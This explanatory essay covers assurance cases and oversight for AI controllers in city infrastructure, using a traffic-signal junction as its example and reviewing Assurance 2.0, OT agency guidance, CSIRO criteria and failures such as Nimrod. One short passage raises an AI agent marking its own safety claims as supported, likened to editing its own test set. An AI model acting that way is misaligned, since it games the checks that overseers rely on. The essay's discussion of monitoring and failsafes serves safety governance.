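Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard for the argument in their own approach, Assurance 2.0. They want a strong case to rest on established theories, to hold up when people argue against it, and to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. Reviewers write their doubts into the case as "defeaters", and the engineers have to answer each one or openly accept that it remains. The last column of the junction's table is a short list of defeaters. After an update, the city can start with that list instead of rereading the whole document.

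The standard is hard to meet with a neural network, since somebody can nearly always think of realistic traffic that would make the network fail. The city can then either make the claim about the guard instead, or record the doubt and decide whether to accept it.

### Keeping the case up to date

A written case starts to go out of date as soon as someone signs it. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to operating data so that people learn when an assumption stops holding. At the junction, software could measure the share of people still on the crossing when their time runs out. If that share passed 1 in 1,000, the guard claim would change from "supported" to "in doubt", and the junction would use the longer clearance time until an engineer had reviewed the problem.

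This works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down and found a way to measure. The count would have picked up the care home, but it wouldn't have shown that the detectors miss bicycles. Maintaining the case is tedious, so people may be tempted to let an AI agent do it. An agent could usefully flag claims whose evidence is out of date, but it shouldn't be able to mark them as supported, for the same reason that it shouldn't edit its own test set.

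Operating data can also allow a city to expand in steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, failure-free hours can support about ten times as many hours of further operation. At that rate, 876 hours of testing (about 37 days) would support one junction for a year. A year without failure would then support ten junctions for the next year, and those ten would support a hundred. The 95% confidence has to come from conventional engineering, so the method suits the guard far better than the network. A redesigned guard would also have to start again with fresh evidence.

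In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI. They look for extensions to conventional methods that would bring AI systems closer to the integrity of ordinary safety-critical systems. They claim that combining these extensions in one framework "may go some way" towards closing the gap.

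The city could approve version 3 with a list of the remaining doubts and a deadline for resolving each, for example "detection of cyclists after dark not verified, review by 1 March". If the deadline passes without an answer, the junction goes back to the fixed plan at night. For a system that changes every six months, this list is more useful than a single signature because the next reviewer can see where the last one was unsure.

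### Guidance for infrastructure operators

The methods described so far could apply to any autonomous machine. The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025 is specific to operational technology (OT). It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT at all, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, the agencies advise operators to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before they turn to a more complex one. At the junction, operators would compare the learned controller with a well-tuned actuated signal and drop the project if the gain is too small to justify the assurance work.

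The guidance is firmest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), partly because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model could summarise a junction's fault reports, but it shouldn't decide whether the road is clear. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, but the guidance doesn't describe any test that a model could pass to qualify for one.

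The agencies are more permissive about other kinds of AI. They would limit active control of OT without a human in the loop. If an AI system changes the control logic itself, they want safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the state of the equipment to trigger mandatory human intervention. They let the operator set the thresholds for returning to non-AI control. A city might choose two failed detectors, or ten refusals by the guard in an hour. Two pieces of their advice are especially useful for agents: sending data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access into it, and logging the AI's actions under an identity that nobody could confuse with a person's.

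The weakest part is the worked example, a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures. Its success criteria are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The example requires reliable detection but sets no limit on missed failures. A model could meet all three criteria by catching many small faults and still miss one that destroys the generator. An operator who copied the template would have a business case with some safety requirements, which falls well short of an assurance case.

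The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. Sharma and Pursiainen point to two ISO/IEC documents from 2024 that come closer to fitting city systems. TR 5469 covers the use of AI in safety-related functions and the use of non-AI functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that they can. A reviewer could base a simple test on TS 8200 by switching the junction to its fixed plan 100 times and recording how long each handover takes.

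### CSIRO's five criteria

Thapa and colleagues, the CSIRO team, propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would work in real infrastructure:

1. The time from the start of a problem until someone has contained it.
2. Explanations that help an operator decide whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation.
3. Robustness against attacks that combine several methods.
4. Control over the supply chain, including fast rollback of a suspect component.
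5. Incident response that covers models, prompts, documents and tool permissions as well as computers.

The criterion on containment time changes what an engineer would try to improve. Researchers usually report how accurately or how quickly a detector works. Thapa and colleagues count everything up to the moment when somebody confirms that the danger is over. Suppose a failed detector leaves the controller blind to a side street:

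| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 2 min |
| An operator confirms that the alarm is real | 4 min |
| The operator works out what is wrong | 3 min |
| A supervisor approves the fixed plan | 5 min |
| The junction switches over | 1 min |
| The operator sees the queue clearing | 2 min |
| Total | 17 min |

Letting the operator switch plans without asking permission would save five minutes and cost almost nothing, while a monitor that raised the alarm in ten seconds would save less than two minutes.

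Thapa and colleagues also explain why safeguards from research papers often fail to reach operators. Researchers tend to assume full access to the model, good data and repeatable offline tests. A utility runs a continuous service with short maintenance windows, old equipment and components that only the supplier can open. It may therefore be unable to use a defence that needs frequent retraining or access to the weights, even if that defence scored well in tests.

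Thapa and colleagues derived the criteria from published literature and call them "not a complete compliance framework". The criteria have no pass marks, so two reviewers could apply them to the same junction and disagree about the result.

### NIST's unfinished profile

The US standards agency NIST has announced an AI profile for critical infrastructure but doesn't appear to have published even a draft. Sheh and Stanley (2026) described the plan in *Concept Note* in April. The profile would adapt NIST's general framework for AI risk to infrastructure, with its old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and would help operators tell suppliers what they require. It would also give practical steps for people at any level of expertise, which small cities would probably value most. NIST has also announced a revision of the general framework, which dates from 2023, on its *AI Risk Management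 Framework* page.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) is a new draft of the agency's main guide for such systems, open for comment until 30 November. The announced changes include more on water systems and building automation but don't mention AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for guidance on incidents that involve AI, with one part on attacks and possibly a second on malfunctions and unintended actions. The second part would matter a lot to cities because a learning system can go wrong in many ways without an attacker.

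None of this guidance comes with results from an operating city service. The joint guidance uses a fictional generator as its example, the CSIRO criteria use a hypothetical grid, and NIST's profile doesn't exist yet, so nobody can try it. The advice may still be right, and much of it repeats what engineers learned from problems with older systems. But nobody has yet shown that cities that follow it have fewer failures, or how much following it costs.

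### When the case becomes paperwork

An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as a form to complete. People may make the same assumption about a signal controller that has run for three years without trouble.

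A more recent example is Ajax, a British armoured vehicle whose trials the army halted after soldiers reported harm from noise and vibration. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) uses the programme to study how formal oversight breaks down. The problems it traces include "decontextualised assurance", the suppression of feedback, and a tendency to discount what people knew from experience. The equivalent in a city would be a case full of simulator results that nobody had shown to the night-shift operators, who could have pointed out that the detectors miss bicycles.

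Confirmation bias makes this worse. Whoever writes the case has to argue that the system is safe, and so notices evidence for that more readily than evidence against it. Leaving the case unwritten wouldn't remove the bias. The supplier would still believe in its product, and others would have no written argument to challenge.

The better remedy is to pay an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the case. The reviewer should report to the official who accepts the risk, not to the project manager, who may be under pressure to finish. The reviewer also needs the raw logs, because a summary leaves things out.

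The city can also check the reviewer by planting errors in a copy of the case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewer finds six of them along with three real errors. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the case had about five real errors (3 ÷ 0.6), and about two remain. Planted errors are probably easier to spot, so two is a low estimate. If the reviewer finds only two of the ten planted errors, the city has reason to doubt all their earlier approvals.

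### Who has the people and the access?

Independent review needs specialists, and most cities have few or none. The agencies behind the joint guidance warn that OT staff may misread an AI system's output or be unable to fix the system when it goes wrong. Thapa and colleagues find that security teams also often can't interpret a model's outputs or audit where its components came from.

The UK's nuclear regulator commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which considers how to handle the uncertainty that AI brings into nuclear operations. If a national nuclear regulator needs outside help with this, a town's transport department can hardly be expected to manage alone.

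Sharing the work is the obvious answer. Suppose a full case for the signal controller takes 60 days of specialist work, of which 50 concern the product and 10 the city's own junctions. If 20 cities each do everything, they spend 1,200 days. If they share the product part, they spend

50 + 20 × 10 = 250 days.

If the shared team misses a flaw, all 20 cities miss it. Having two teams work separately on the product part would bring the total to 300 days, still a quarter of the original figure, and the extra time seems well worth it. Each city's ten days of local work can't be shared, since laboratory staff wouldn't know about the care home.

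Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) already gives electric utilities a common way to assess whether they are ready for AI. It cites industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments, and attributes most of the failures to a poor match between business needs and what the organisation can do. The figure measures financial return, not safety, but a utility that lacks the right staff to earn a return on an AI system probably can't keep its assurance case up to date either.

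A reviewer also needs access to information held by the supplier. The training data, the full test results and the record of changes between versions would be much more useful than the model's weights, which would be of very little use. A supplier can let a reviewer see this material at the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Suppliers will resist less if one reviewer works for 20 customers than if each customer sends its own.

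A city should ask for this before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Besides the terms on updates and notice, the city could require the supplier to hand over the assurance case itself in an editable form. It could also require the supplier to tell every customer when one of them finds a defeater. If one city discovers that the detectors miss bicycles, the other 19 should hear about it that week. A small city has little bargaining power with a large supplier, which is another reason to buy jointly.

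Contracts don't settle who is responsible when several public bodies use AI on the same road. The traffic department's controller, the bus company's scheduling system and the ambulance dispatcher's route planner might each have a sound case and still interfere with one another in ways that none of the cases covers. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is one of the first from a national government, but it concerns use within an organisation. Until someone writes better rules, one of the bodies has to agree to take responsibility for a joint case, and the others have to tell it when they change something.

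A city that can't find a reviewer, or can't get the supplier to open its records, can still choose what it buys. Its own engineers can check a guard, a fixed plan and a set of operating conditions. Those checks could be enough to justify buying a learned controller whose worst failure is a long queue. They wouldn't be enough for an agent with a login to the pumps, because the case for that agent would depend on parts the city can't check.
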